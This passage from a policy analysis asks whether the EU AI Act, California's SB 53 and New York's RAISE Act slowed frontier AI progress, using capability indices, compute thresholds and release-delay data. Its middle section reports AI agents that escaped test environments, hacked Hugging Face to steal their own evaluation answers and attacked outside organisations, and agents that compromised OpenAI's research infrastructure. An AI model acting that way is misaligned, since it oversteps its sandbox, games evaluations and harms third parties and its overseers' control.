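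Unlike the AI Act, SB 53 explicitly covers internal use. The framework must address catastrophic risks from models the company uses in-house, including the risk that a model evades human oversight. By default, the company also sends the state a summary of its assessments of those risks every three months. SB 53 does not give the state power to stop the company from using a model, even if a summary is alarming.

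If a company's framework promised to pause training at some level of capability, however, breaking that promise would violate SB 53. The company could still change the framework if it published the new version and its reasons within 30 days. Because the law gives voluntary commitments some legal force, it also gives companies a reason to keep them vague.

Governor Hochul objected that the original bill for New York's RAISE Act imposed "broad compliance obligations on large-scale models without adequate specificity". The amendments she signed on 27 March 2026 brought it closer to SB 53, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The bill that the legislature passed in June 2025 would have barred developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The final version replaces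 that ban with paperwork requirements.

New York's RAISE Act will require the largest developers to file disclosures and to publish and follow a risk framework, with internal-use provisions modelled on California's. Developers will have 72 hours to report a safety incident, according to the governor's press release, cited in Morrison Foerster's *New York Enacts the RAISE Act Regulating Frontier AI Models*. The act lets a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services write rules, so its requirements could become stricter without another vote. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) describes some of the act's provisions as a marked departure from California's.

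The state penalties are small for companies of this size. SB 53 allows up to $1 million per violation, and RAISE up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. A company with $40 billion in annual sales takes in $1 million about every 13 minutes. The AI Act allows fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover, which would be $1.2 billion for the same company.

### What SB 1047 would have done

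SB 1047 would have required developers to have cybersecurity protections, a way to shut the model down completely, and a written safety protocol before starting a sufficiently large and expensive training run. They would also have had to assess the finished model before using it for anything beyond training and evaluation. The bill would have prohibited such use, as well as public release, if there was an unreasonable risk that the model would cause or materially enable a critical harm, such as mass casualties.

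This would probably have covered a company that used an unreleased model to do AI research. SB 53 requires the same company to describe the risk and how it manages it, whereas SB 1047 would have required it to stop if the risk was unreasonable. California's attorney general could have sought a court order against a developer that broke the rules, and independent auditors would have checked compliance every year.

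Even so, the bill didn't require a licence, so a developer could have started training as soon as its safeguards were ready. Building a shutdown system and better security might have caused a one-off delay, and much of that work would have carried over to the next model. A lasting slowdown would have been likely only if developers kept finding unreasonable risks, or if fear of liability made them repeat long assessments for each generation of models. Nobody can check these guesses, because Governor Newsom vetoed the bill.

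### Agents that escaped from tests

Incidents in the summer of 2026 raised the question of how far the AI Act's research exemption extends. In July, OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had broken out of a test environment. According to The Next Web, the models exploited a previously unknown flaw in third-party software to reach the internet, then hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, to steal the answers to their own evaluation. Anthropic then disclosed that one of its models had reached the internet during testing and attacked three outside organisations.

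OpenAI and Anthropic both gave the Commission documents voluntarily. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises frontier models, judged them insufficient and sent formal requests for information, according to Euronews reporting cited in *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026). In December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations, which could open that month or in January. The Commission confirmed only that it was assessing the companies' replies, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). The Commission has not found that either company broke the law.

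Barry Scannell, a technology lawyer at William Fry, thinks the Act clearly doesn't cover development and testing. He told Euronews it would be a stretch to treat an agent as "put into service" because it escaped, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026). Nobody supplied the agent to a customer or decided to use it for its intended purpose. The exception for real-world testing may not help the Commission either. It seems to cover only deliberate trials outside the laboratory, and neither company chose to test its model on other people's systems.

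A Commission official, speaking anonymously, read the Act differently, saying that the Commission would not enforce it during testing but could enforce it if a model escaped and affected the EU market. The breach at Hugging Face affected customers in the EU. The Commission compares such an escape to a virus escaping from a laboratory. It also told MLex (2026) that internal use like that in these tests might count as placing a model on the market. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute similarly argues that the exemption can't leave a "regulatory black hole" once an experimental agent is operating in the real world.

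Scannell's reading fits the wording better, since Article 2(8) has no explicit exception for accidents. The official's reading fits the Act's purpose, and the exemption does require research to comply with other EU law. Whether the models had been released could also matter. MLex describes OpenAI's models as unreleased, while The Next Web identifies one of them as OpenAI's flagship, Sol. If one of the models was already on sale in Europe, it would be much harder to argue that an exemption for work done before release covers that model.

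The two main theories against the companies could affect the pace of research differently. If the Act applies only when a model escapes, developers mainly need better containment, and a developer that never loses control of a model can carry on as before. But people familiar with the matter also told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. If the courts accepted that theory, the Commission could use the Act as written to examine how companies test models they have never released. Sergey Lagodinsky, a Green member of the European Parliament who helped negotiate the Act, told MLex that it would need updating if the exemption proved broad enough to cover escaped models.

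### The Commission's powers and the Digital Omnibus

Most of the Act's duties on general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, but for the first year the Commission could not fine companies for breaking them. It also promised to treat signatories of the Code as acting in good faith even if they had not yet met every commitment. Models already on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. Any effect of enforcement, as opposed to preparation, would therefore have begun only recently.

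Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand information, evaluate a model directly and require a developer to reduce its risks. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Elisabetta Righini, a partner at the law firm Sidley Austin, notes in a report by The Next Web that refusing an information request or blocking an evaluation is itself punishable. That gives the Commission much more leverage than it had earlier in 2026, when it spent months seeking access to Anthropic's Mythos before the company agreed in June.

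Article 93 of the Act allows the Commission to request that a developer restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and the Commission can fine a developer that doesn't comply. Scannell, however, told MLex that the AI Office can't restrict a model from the European market and that fines are its strongest weapon. Scannell is right that the pressure ultimately comes from the fine. In either case, the power concerns the model's availability in Europe, so a developer could withdraw a model from the EU and keep using it in California to train the next one.

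The Digital Omnibus, an amendment to the Act in force since 27 July 2026, did not change this timetable. It postponed the rules for "high-risk" AI systems, such as those used in hiring or built into regulated products, to 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the type of system. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) attributes the change to late technical standards and national authorities that were not ready. The amendment also gave companies whose generative systems were already on sale four more months to add machine-readable marks to AI-made content. News that the EU had "delayed the AI Act" therefore has little bearing on frontier development, because the duties on frontier models were not postponed.

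The Omnibus strengthened enforcement in some respects. It gave the AI Office sole authority over most AI systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, which would include most chatbots from the leading developers. The office can inspect and seal business premises in the EU, order these systems off the market, and impose daily penalties of up to 5% of a company's average daily turnover. These powers apply to products and add no new duty on training.

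### How release rules could still affect research

Lost revenue is the most obvious indirect way for regulation to slow progress. Suppose a company has $40 billion in annual sales, a quarter of them in the EU, and a new model would raise sales by 20%. Holding the model back from the EU for three months would cost it $500 million. If the company spent $30 billion a year on computing and cut that budget by the full $500 million, it would have 1.7% less computing power that year. With computing power growing fourfold a year, that would put it about four days behind. A three-month delay worldwide would cost $2 billion and put it about 18 days behind.

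These figures are illustrative, and the real effect could easily be smaller, because companies can borrow or raise money from investors to cover a temporary loss. A company already short of money might suffer more, especially if a rival released a similar model first and kept the customers.

Compliance also takes staff time. Lawyers and policy staff can write much of the paperwork, but evaluations need people who understand the model and computing power that could otherwise go to experiments. The Code requires companies to update the report on their most capable models at least every six months, with some exceptions, and SB 53's summaries are due quarterly by default. Because the work recurs, it slows progress if it takes researchers away from research each time, though probably only slightly unless it takes a large share of their time.

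The effect of caution is harder to estimate. After the escapes, a developer might cut its training environments off from the internet or require a security review before each long test. Agents that learn by working on live websites would then have less to practise on. The AI Act wouldn't have required these changes, and an embarrassing failure might lead a company to make them anyway, so even a clear change in its behaviour would be difficult to attribute to the law.

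Caution could also lead a company to use a model only internally. SB 53's transparency report requirement and most of the AI Act's duties apply only when a developer releases a model, so a company can postpone them by delaying the release while its researchers keep using the model.

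## Capability trends before and after the laws took effect

If the laws sharply slowed the public frontier, capability scores should rise less steeply after the laws took effect. The dates to check are 2 August 2025, when the EU's duties on general-purpose models began; 1 January 2026, when California's SB 53 took effect; and 2 August 2026, when the European Commission gained the power to enforce the EU duties.

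### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI's latest trend analysis uses scores downloaded on 1 September 2026. The frontier for models without reasoning rose by 6 points a year from March 2023 to February 2025. The frontier has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models came out in September 2024. All three legal dates fall within the period this faster trend covers or just after it.

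| Date | Legal change | Highest score so far | Trend line | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 August 2025 | EU duties begin | 147.5 (o3-pro) | 149.9 | Record reached 155.1 in December |
| 1 January 2026 | SB 53 takes effect | 155.1 (GPT-5.2 Pro) | 155.8 | Record reached 162.5 in June |
| 2 August 2026 | EU enforcement begins | 162.5 (Claude Fable 5) | 164.0 | No new record in the data by 1 September |

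A line through the five record-setting models released before August 2025 rises by 14.4 points a year, and a line through the eight later ones rises by 16.7. GPT-5 is in the later group because it came out five days after the EU duties began, but OpenAI must have nearly finished it before then. Moving it to the earlier group changes the slopes to 14.0 and 18.3. The pace went up, if anything, but the difference between the original slopes is 2.2 points, with a standard error of about 2.5. The data are consistent with a steady pace, and also with a slowdown of up to roughly a quarter.

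Whether progress slowed after SB 53 took effect depends on the method used to measure it. The record rose by 7.6 points in the five months before the law took effect and by 7.4 in the seven months after, which are annual rates of about 18 and 13 points, a slowdown of 30%. But fitting lines to the record-setting models gives 13.1 points a year up to December 2025 and 18.6 from February to June 2026, a speed-up of 42%. Both results are weak evidence of the law's effect, because the first method starts from an unusually low record and ends almost eight weeks after the last new record, and the second relies on only four models after the law took effect.

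The third date is the most tempting for a critic of regulation. Claude Fable 5 set its record on 9 June 2026, and nothing in Epoch's data had beaten it twelve weeks later. That was the longest wait since early 2025. By 1 September the trend line had reached about 165.2, or 2.7 points above the record, which is around ten weeks of progress. However, most of the wait came before the Commission could enforce anything, and a record always slips below a rising line until the next one replaces it. Claude Opus 5 came within a point of it in July. Two models from November, Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, now top the index, according to Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*

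Comparing companies is more informative than comparing the whole frontier before and after a given date. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread that began in 2024, nostalgebraist (2024) responded to METR's November 2026 report on Anthropic by pointing out that the two leading companies sped up at different times. OpenAI's slope roughly doubled in 2024, while Anthropic's did so only in late 2025. Epoch's scores support this. Anthropic's best score rose by about 12.5 points a year from Claude 3 Opus to Claude Opus 4.1, which came out three days after the EU duties began, and by about 21 points a year from then until Fable 5. OpenAI faced the same duties at the same time, and its pace barely changed. The duties are therefore a poor explanation for Anthropic's acceleration, and it seems unlikely that they had a common effect large enough to dominate both companies' trends.

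nostalgebraist suspects that Anthropic's jump came from large-scale reinforcement learning, which arrived there later than at OpenAI. METR gives more of the credit to AI that does research. This disagreement matters for regulation too, because a one-time gain from a new training method says little about how fast Anthropic would have gone on improving without the laws.

The scores also change. Gemini 3 Pro scored 153.99 in an earlier version of Epoch AI's data and 153.06 in September 2026, a difference equal to about three weeks of progress. Epoch has since changed the statistical model behind the index, as *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* (Barry, 2026) explains. More fundamentally, *General capability* (Lewis, 2026) argues that no measure of AI capability works like a thermometer, on which each degree is the same amount of heat.

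### Time horizons and prediction error

Epoch AI dates a separate break in the task time horizon trend to October 2024, when growth became 40% faster. That was ten months before the first EU duties on these models took effect. Most later estimates give even shorter doubling times.

| Estimate | Doubling time | Implied growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| Long-run average, as of August 2025 | 210 days | 3.3 times |
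| 2024 | 185 days | 3.9 times |
| January to August 2025 | 135 days | 6.5 times |
| Models since 2023, as of January 2026 | 131 days | 6.9 times |
| As of November 2026 | about 3.6 months | 10 times |

The first three figures come from Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, and the fourth from METR (2026). The last comes from Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, an account of METR's newest update that also puts GPT-6 Astra's horizon at about a working week, or 40 hours. The last figure seems about right, since the horizon doubled just over four times from GPT-5's 2 hours and 17 minutes in the roughly fifteen months between GPT-5 and the update.

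These estimates cover overlapping periods and use different tasks. When METR enlarged its task set in January 2026, the estimated doubling time for models since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. The change in the test made measured progress 26% faster. A law would need a fairly large effect to be distinguishable from a change of that size.

The series also has fewer data points in the period most useful for judging SB 53. METR corrected an error in its calculations in March 2026. In May it added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, along with its warning about horizons above 16 hours. It had published no horizons for GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 or Grok 4.3 that summer, and it doesn't promise to cover every important model.

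The sharpest change in trend in any of these series came a month after California's SB 53 took effect. OpenAI published the log-perplexity of 13 of its models on its own code, measured before any reinforcement learning. Log-perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) reports that it fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. SB 53's paperwork requirements are not a plausible cause of the acceleration.

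### Benchmark results and failed forecasts

Scores on individual benchmarks rose steeply through the same period. The best model scored 8% on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions in many disciplines, when Phan and colleagues introduced it in early 2025. In November 2026 Anthropic reported 74.2% for Claude Fable 5.2, though that model could use tools, which may account for some of the gain. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, the top score rose from 40% at the end of 2025 to 94% by September 2026. SB 53 was in force for nearly all of that time.

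However, benchmarks like these can't show whether EU enforcement slows progress. A month after the Commission's enforcement powers took effect, FrontierMath scores could rise by only 6 more percentage points, so they must now flatten whatever the Commission does.

AI progress has been faster than nearly everyone forecast. If it had fallen short of forecasts made before a law applied, the law would have been one possible cause. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of predictions, including Todd's own. Superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting geopolitical events, underestimated progress the most, along with the general public. AI experts did somewhat better. The heads of AI companies were slightly too optimistic, and what they expected in six months tended to take between six and eighteen.

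| Measure | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 32% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | 23% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| METR's 80% time horizon | 3 hours by the end of 2026 (most forecasters) | Reached in April 2026 |
| OpenAI and Anthropic's combined annualised revenue | $90 billion by the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
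| AI solves an open mathematics problem of Millennium Prize standing | About 2054 (median of over 1,000 AI researchers) | September 2026 |

Todd made the FrontierMath forecast in August 2025, the month the EU duties began, and was more bullish than most. The forecast missed partly because Todd doubted that the faster trend since 2024 would last, and so aimed halfway between the fast trend and the slow one. Todd also failed to see that scores follow a logarithmic curve, on which going from 2% to 4% is as big a step as going from 10% to 20%.

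These misses are evidence against a large, unexpected drag from regulation. They are weaker evidence about an expected drag, because anyone forecasting in August 2025 could have known the AI Act's timetable and allowed for it. Forecasters may also have misjudged the technology by so much that the error hid a real legal effect. In the other direction, Todd reports that events have moved 70–90% as fast as in *AI 2027*, an especially aggressive scenario published before any of the three dates. Regulation could account for the missing 10–30%, but an overly optimistic scenario explains it at least as well.

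### What else changed in the same months

Progress that speeds up after a law takes effect may still be slower than it would have been without the law, and there were strong reasons to expect a speed-up in 2026. One is that frontier companies' revenue, much of which pays for computing power, was growing faster each year. Excluding Google's Gemini, it grew 3.2 times in 2024, 4.7 times in 2025 and at an annualised rate of 8 times in early 2026, according to Todd in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*

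AI also took over more of the research. The November edition of OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in March 2026 the company's agents completed, without help, 23% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. The estimate for October was 46%. Results varied widely by type of work. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that the agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for inference, the running of finished models. The September edition of *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the agents' total running time in the research organisation was less than the staff's working time before June, but 3.1 times as much by mid-August.

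Anthropic also reports that its staff merged eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026) calculates that coding agents alone must have more than doubled a researcher's effective output at Anthropic. The calculation assumes that a line of code is worth as much as it used to be, and some of Kwa's colleagues at METR disagree with it.

The frontier's pace rose from 14.4 points a year before August 2025 to 16.7 afterward, but the laws could still have slowed it. As a rough illustration, if money and AI assistance would have raised the pace by 30% without any law, it would have reached 18.7 points a year, and the actual 16.7 would be an 11% slowdown. If they would have doubled the pace, the slowdown would be 42%. A loss that big is hard to believe, given how little the laws require during training, but that judgment comes from reading the laws. The scores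 alone can't show how large any slowdown was, because nobody knows how much money and AI assistance would have raised the pace across the industry.

Some delays also had little to do with regulation. On 20 July 2026, OpenAI found that its agents had compromised its research infrastructure. It shut down the service it used for training and paused reinforcement learning on its newest models for two weeks. On 7 August, after early signs that its Astra model might have critical cyber capabilities, it restricted that model to more secure systems. Computing power for Astra-class models in the workloads it analysed fell by a further 59% in the following week, though other models took up about 85% of what Astra lost. The Commission's enforcement powers began on 2 August, between these two events, so a study of OpenAI's output around that date could easily mistake the effects of the security failure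 for those of EU regulation. Security and regulation aren't entirely separate causes, since OpenAI made the August change under its own safety framework and SB 53 requires large developers to follow the frameworks they publish. Even so, the company gives the security problems as the reason.

Public scores can also leave out restricted models. Mythos Preview isn't in Epoch's series of record-setting models, in which Fable 5 is the first from Anthropic since reasoning models arrived. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* estimates that the jump at Mythos equaled more than eight months of ordinary progress. The essay suggests that the gain may be temporary, because Mythos seems to belong to a new and larger class of models, and later models might return to a slower pace as computing power falls back to its trend.

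Benchmarks may also be a poor measure of progress. Hong tested six models on real work from Epoch's staff, and none met Epoch's standard for an employee, including the two at the top of Epoch's index. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares time horizons extrapolated from benchmark scores with success rates on actual work inside the companies. At 80% reliability, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times as long as Google's. OpenAI's internal horizon also grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than the extrapolations implied. It is the only measure here that clearly lagged expectations after EU enforcement began. But those expectations came from benchmarks that already greatly overstated the models' ability in June, and OpenAI had halted some of its training for part of that time.

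## Compute thresholds and decisions about training runs

Several laws impose duties on developers whose training runs exceed a compute threshold, and developers can avoid these duties by training smaller models. A cluster of training runs just below the thresholds would suggest that developers are doing this, but it would slow frontier progress only if some of those runs would otherwise have been frontier runs.

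### The lines and what they trigger

| Law | Threshold | Duties above it |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | 10^23 FLOP (a guide, not a strict test) | Documentation, copyright policy, summary of training data |
| EU AI Act, systemic risk | 10^25 FLOP | Notice to the Commission, evaluations, risk reduction, incident reports, security |
| Executive Order 14110, US (revoked) | 10^26 operations for a model; 10^20 operations per second for a data centre | Reports to the government |
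| SB 1047, California (never law) | 10^26 operations and a training cost above $100 million | Safety protocol, shutdown system, audits |
| SB 53, California | 10^26 operations | Transparency and incident reports |
| SB 53, large developers | The same, plus annual revenue above $500 million | Published risk framework, summaries of risks from internal use |
| RAISE Act, New York (from January 2027) | 10^26 operations, plus annual revenue above $500 million | Risk framework, disclosures, incident reports |

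*Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) placed the frontier of its day between 10^25 and 10^26 operations. The EU threshold therefore covered leading models that already existed, while the American threshold was aimed at the next generation. Exceeding the EU threshold creates only a presumption of systemic risk. The Commission can also classify a smaller model as a systemic risk if its capabilities or impact are comparable, so training just under 10^25 does not guarantee that a model will avoid the classification.

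### Estimating a model's compute

For a standard language model, the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) accept a simple approximation:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the model's adjustable numbers, and tokens are the word fragments it learns from. Processing one token takes about two operations per parameter, and working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more. Meta's Llama 3.1-405B has 405 billion parameters and trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens, which gives

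6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP

That is nearly four times the EU's systemic-risk threshold and well under half of the American one.

A developer can also estimate a training run's compute by multiplying the number of chips by the running time, the chips' peak speed and the share of that speed they achieve. Running at half their peak speed, 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips would pass 10^25 operations in about 23 days and 10^26 in about eight months.

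The Commission counts towards the threshold all computation that adds to the model's capabilities before deployment, including reinforcement learning and generating private synthetic data, even samples the developer discards. It leaves out evaluations, failed experiments and the training of a "parent" model from which the developer distils a smaller one. A company could therefore train a very large model, keep it in-house, and sell Europeans a distilled version with a much lower official compute count. The threshold would then change what the company released but not reduce the size of its largest training run.

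Estimates may also be off by 30%. A developer that reported 9 × 10^24 FLOP in good faith might have used 1.17 × 10^25, so the legal threshold is somewhat imprecise.

### Looking for a cluster

Epoch AI published a list in mid-2025 of 33 models that it estimated at 10^25 FLOP or more. Sorted by the year each developer announced its model, they are:

| Year | At or above 10^25 | Of which at or above 10^26 |
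|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 4 | 0 |
| 2024 | 18 | 0 |
| 2025, to about mid-year | 11 | 2 (Grok-3 and Claude Opus 4) |

The last column is a minimum, because Epoch gives no figure for eight of the 33. More recent numbers are mostly projections. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected about 30 notable models above 10^26 by the start of 2027, with a plausible range of 10 to 80. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) projected 165 models above 10^25 by the end of 2028, including 81 above 10^26.

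Six of the 25 models with a compute figure are between 1.0 and 1.2 × 10^25, just above the EU's threshold, where we would expect a gap if developers had been avoiding it. Some models did finish just below the threshold, including Meta's Llama-3 70B and its video model Movie Gen. But three months after Llama-3 70B, Meta's larger Llama 3.1-405B used far more than 10^25, which suggests that Meta wasn't trying to stay under the threshold.

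This is weak evidence, though. Developers had announced every model on the list before the EU duties began in August 2025, so the list could show only avoidance in anticipation of those duties. Some of the six models just above the line came from Chinese developers that may not have planned to sell in Europe. Epoch also names 22 models that it thinks are below 10^25 but can't rule out being above it, which is more than enough to contain a cluster just below the line.

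The estimates are also too rough to detect a cluster of models just below the threshold. When a company keeps its training details secret, Epoch often infers the compute from benchmark scores, and in its tests these estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. Suppose ten developers had each stopped at 9 × 10^24 FLOP, and the errors followed a bell curve on a logarithmic scale. Four or five of the ten would appear to be above the threshold, and only one or two would appear between 7 × 10^24 and 10^25. Some estimates also depend on judgment. Inflection-2.5's developer reported using 40% of GPT-4's compute, which would put the model at 8.4 × 10^24, but Epoch assumed that it used at least as much as its predecessor and listed it at 10^25.

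Epoch classifies the estimates for nine of the 33 models as high-precision. Three of those nine exceed the threshold by no more than about 20%, so the better data show no sign of avoidance either, but nine models are too few to support a firm conclusion.

### Why GPT-5 was smaller than expected

The largest training runs were growing about fivefold a year, a rate that would have produced a 56-fold increase in the two and a half years after GPT-4. Yet most of the best-performing models of that period used less than three times GPT-4's compute, or under about 6 × 10^25 operations. This is consistent with the American threshold of 10^26 acting as a ceiling, but these numbers alone don't establish that it did.

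GPT-5, the best-known case, probably used less compute than its immediate predecessor, GPT-4.5, which Epoch estimates used 6.4 × 10^25 FLOP. According to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, earlier generations had each used roughly a hundred times the compute of the one before, and continuing that pattern would have required about 10^27 FLOP for GPT-5.

Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) gives technical and commercial reasons for the drop. Developers used to spend about a hundred times as much on pre-training, the first large run on general data, as on the training that followed. From about September 2024, new methods for reasoning models made the later training far more productive, and Epoch estimates that developers could then reach the same performance with about a tenth of the pre-training. In its illustration, a developer that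 spends $2 million on later training can cut pre-training from $200 million to $20 million without losing performance.

OpenAI could have applied the new methods to a model as large as GPT-4.5, but that would have required more experiments and more training data, and Anthropic's models were already beating OpenAI's at coding. Epoch thinks OpenAI chose a smaller model because it was faster. OpenAI's projected spending on computing for research and development still rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025.

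The legal dates fit this explanation better than deliberate avoidance of the thresholds. When GPT-5 came out in August 2025, President Trump had already revoked the 2023 order and Governor Newsom had not yet signed SB 53, so no American law imposed duties at the 10^26 threshold. To stay under the EU's threshold, OpenAI would have had to use less than a sixth of GPT-4.5's compute. xAI had also trained Grok-3 with about 4.6 × 10^26 operations, probably mostly while the 2023 order was still in force.

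Epoch also predicted that the dip would be temporary, because developers would soon run out of easy gains from later training and return to larger runs. OpenAI's pre-training results are consistent with that prediction. As the previous section described, they began improving about seven times as fast after February 2026, when SB 53 was already in force. Better methods could also explain the speedup, but it would be surprising if California's threshold were keeping training runs small.

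### How reasoning models weaken thresholds

Reasoning models perform better partly because they use more computation at inference. The compute thresholds in the EU's rules and SB 53 include the reinforcement learning that produces a reasoning model, but not the computation the finished model uses to answer customers.

Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, gives the example of a capability that requires 10^26 FLOP of training in a model that answers directly. A model trained with 10^24 FLOP, a tenth of the EU's threshold, might match it with repeated attempts and longer reasoning. The example is favourable to inference, and *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) notes that many current techniques reach a plateau that extra inference cannot exceed.

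A fixed compute threshold therefore becomes inaccurate, because some capable models fall below it and growth in computing pushes many unremarkable models above it. The law's effect is also hard to isolate. A company avoiding a training threshold would move computation from training to inference, but companies were already doing that because it improved results.

The rule for modified models has a similar weakness. The Commission treats a company that modifies someone else's model as the provider of a new one only if the modification uses more than a third of the original's training compute. For Llama 3.1-405B, that is about 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP. If the company can't determine or estimate the original figure, it uses a third of the relevant threshold instead, which is about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP for a model with systemic risk. The Commission acknowledges that few modifications are currently this large.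 The reasoning training in Epoch's illustration used a tenth as much compute as the pre-training, so a company could greatly improve an open model and stay well below the one-third threshold. The original developer has less room to do this, because its own later training counts towards the same model's total.

Proposed replacements differ mainly in what they would measure:

- Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the Commission's research centre, would keep training compute but update the line so that it covers only the 10 to 20 most advanced models. On Epoch's mid-2025 list, a line at 3 × 10^25 would have left 12 models, plus up to eight with no figure.
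- *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* suggests two lines, such as 10^26 for pre-training in general and 10^24 for models with further training that lets them benefit from heavy inference.
- *AI Agents Should be Regulated* (2025) would look at how far an agent operates autonomously. It considers inference compute hard to use as a measure, partly because several organisations may run the same agent without knowing about each other.
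- Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, favours more transparency, with monitoring of data, inference compute and algorithmic innovation.
- Ansari assesses 20 ways to monitor, verify or control inference itself. Fifteen already have a technical basis in commercial use, but none is adequate against a highly capable state that runs the models itself.

Rules on inference could affect the pace of research more than the current training thresholds do. A training threshold applies once per model, whereas a developer's own agents use inference all day to write code and run experiments. The effect would depend largely on whether such rules covered internal use.

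The EU has been slow to change its compute threshold. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* that France and Germany pushed for a higher threshold to ease the burden on local firms. In April 2026 the Commission still had not committed to an update, according to Bertuzzi (2026) in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*.

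### A threshold that changed behaviour

French labour law is a useful comparison because firms visibly cluster just below its 50-employee threshold. A firm that reaches 50 employees must set up a works council with a budget of at least 0.3% of payroll and a health and safety committee, among other duties. Aghion, Bergeaud and van Reenen (2023), in *The Impact of Regulation on Innovation*, studied 182,347 firms between 1994 and 2007, nearly all of them small or medium-sized. They found about three times as many firms with 40 to 45 employees as with 50 to 55. A typical smooth size distribution would give a ratio of about 1.5, since smaller firms are more common.

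The share of firms with a patent generally rises with size, but it dipped just below 50 employees. Firms near this threshold might differ in other ways, so Aghion and colleagues also tested how 20,640 exporting manufacturers responded when foreign demand for their products grew. A 10% larger market raised patenting by about 1.1% on average. Firms with 45 to 49 employees responded much less, apparently because they were reluctant to cross the threshold.

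They then used an economic model to estimate the effect on the whole economy. The rules acted like a 2.6% tax on profits and reduced innovation by 5.7%, enough to lower annual growth from about 1.7% to 1.6%. This estimate is less certain than the evidence from firms near the threshold, because it extrapolates to firms far from it. The loss was also confined to incremental patents. Firms that were going to cross the threshold anyway had reason to attempt innovations big enough to carry them well past it. Frontier AI developers are closer to this position.

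French firms cluster just below 50 employees because reaching 50 can lower their profit. If profit is proportional to size, a firm that goes from 49 employees to 50 grows by 2% but then loses 2.6% of its total profit, so it ends up worse off. AI developers, by contrast, face a cost that hardly depends on the size of the training run, and most of them are not close to the compute threshold.

A simple model gives an idea of the difference. Suppose each doubling of compute is worth the same amount to a developer, and the developer has picked the most profitable size of run. Let k be the planned compute divided by the threshold. Cutting the run to the threshold then costs the developer, as a share of the run's planned cost,

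ln(k) − 1 + 1/k

and it is worth doing only if the legal duty costs more than that.

| Planned run | Duty needed to make shrinking worthwhile |
|---|---|
| 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP | 0.4% of the run's cost |
| 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP | 3% |
| 2 × 10^25 FLOP | 19% |
| 10^26 FLOP | 140% |

Based on Epoch's rough cost estimate for GPT-4.5, a training run at the EU's threshold would cost about $30 million. If the duties cost $2 million, developers planning runs of up to about 1.4 × 10^25 FLOP might shrink them to stay below the threshold. A developer planning a run of 10^26 FLOP would not consider doing so unless the duties cost more than the run itself. Fear of fines could raise the perceived cost well above that of the paperwork, but the companies most likely to respond would still be those near the threshold. One example is the French developer Mistral. Epoch estimated that its 2024 model Mistral Large used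 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP, about half of what GPT-4 had used a year earlier.

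## Release delays in Europe compared with the United States

The law's effect is clearer in release dates than in training runs. The main evidence comes from *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*, published in June 2026 by the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation. It covers 375 releases of large language models by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026. A delay means that a model reached the EU or the UK later than the US, and a non-release means that it never arrived there. The researchers used public sources to judge the most likely reason for each delay or non-release.

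A single model can have several release dates. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026), a paper on models whose weights (trained parameters) anyone can download, recommends recording four: when the model is announced, when it becomes available through the developer's own servers, when its weights are published, and when a particular kind of user can run it. The Chinese company Moonshot, for example, offered access to Kimi K3 on the day it announced the model but published the weights eleven days later. Whether a release counts as delayed can depend on which date is used. People in the EU waited 71 days for Claude 3 Opus in Anthropic's web app, but developers there could build on it through the company's programming interface (API) as soon as Americans could.

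| GovAI's results | EU | UK |
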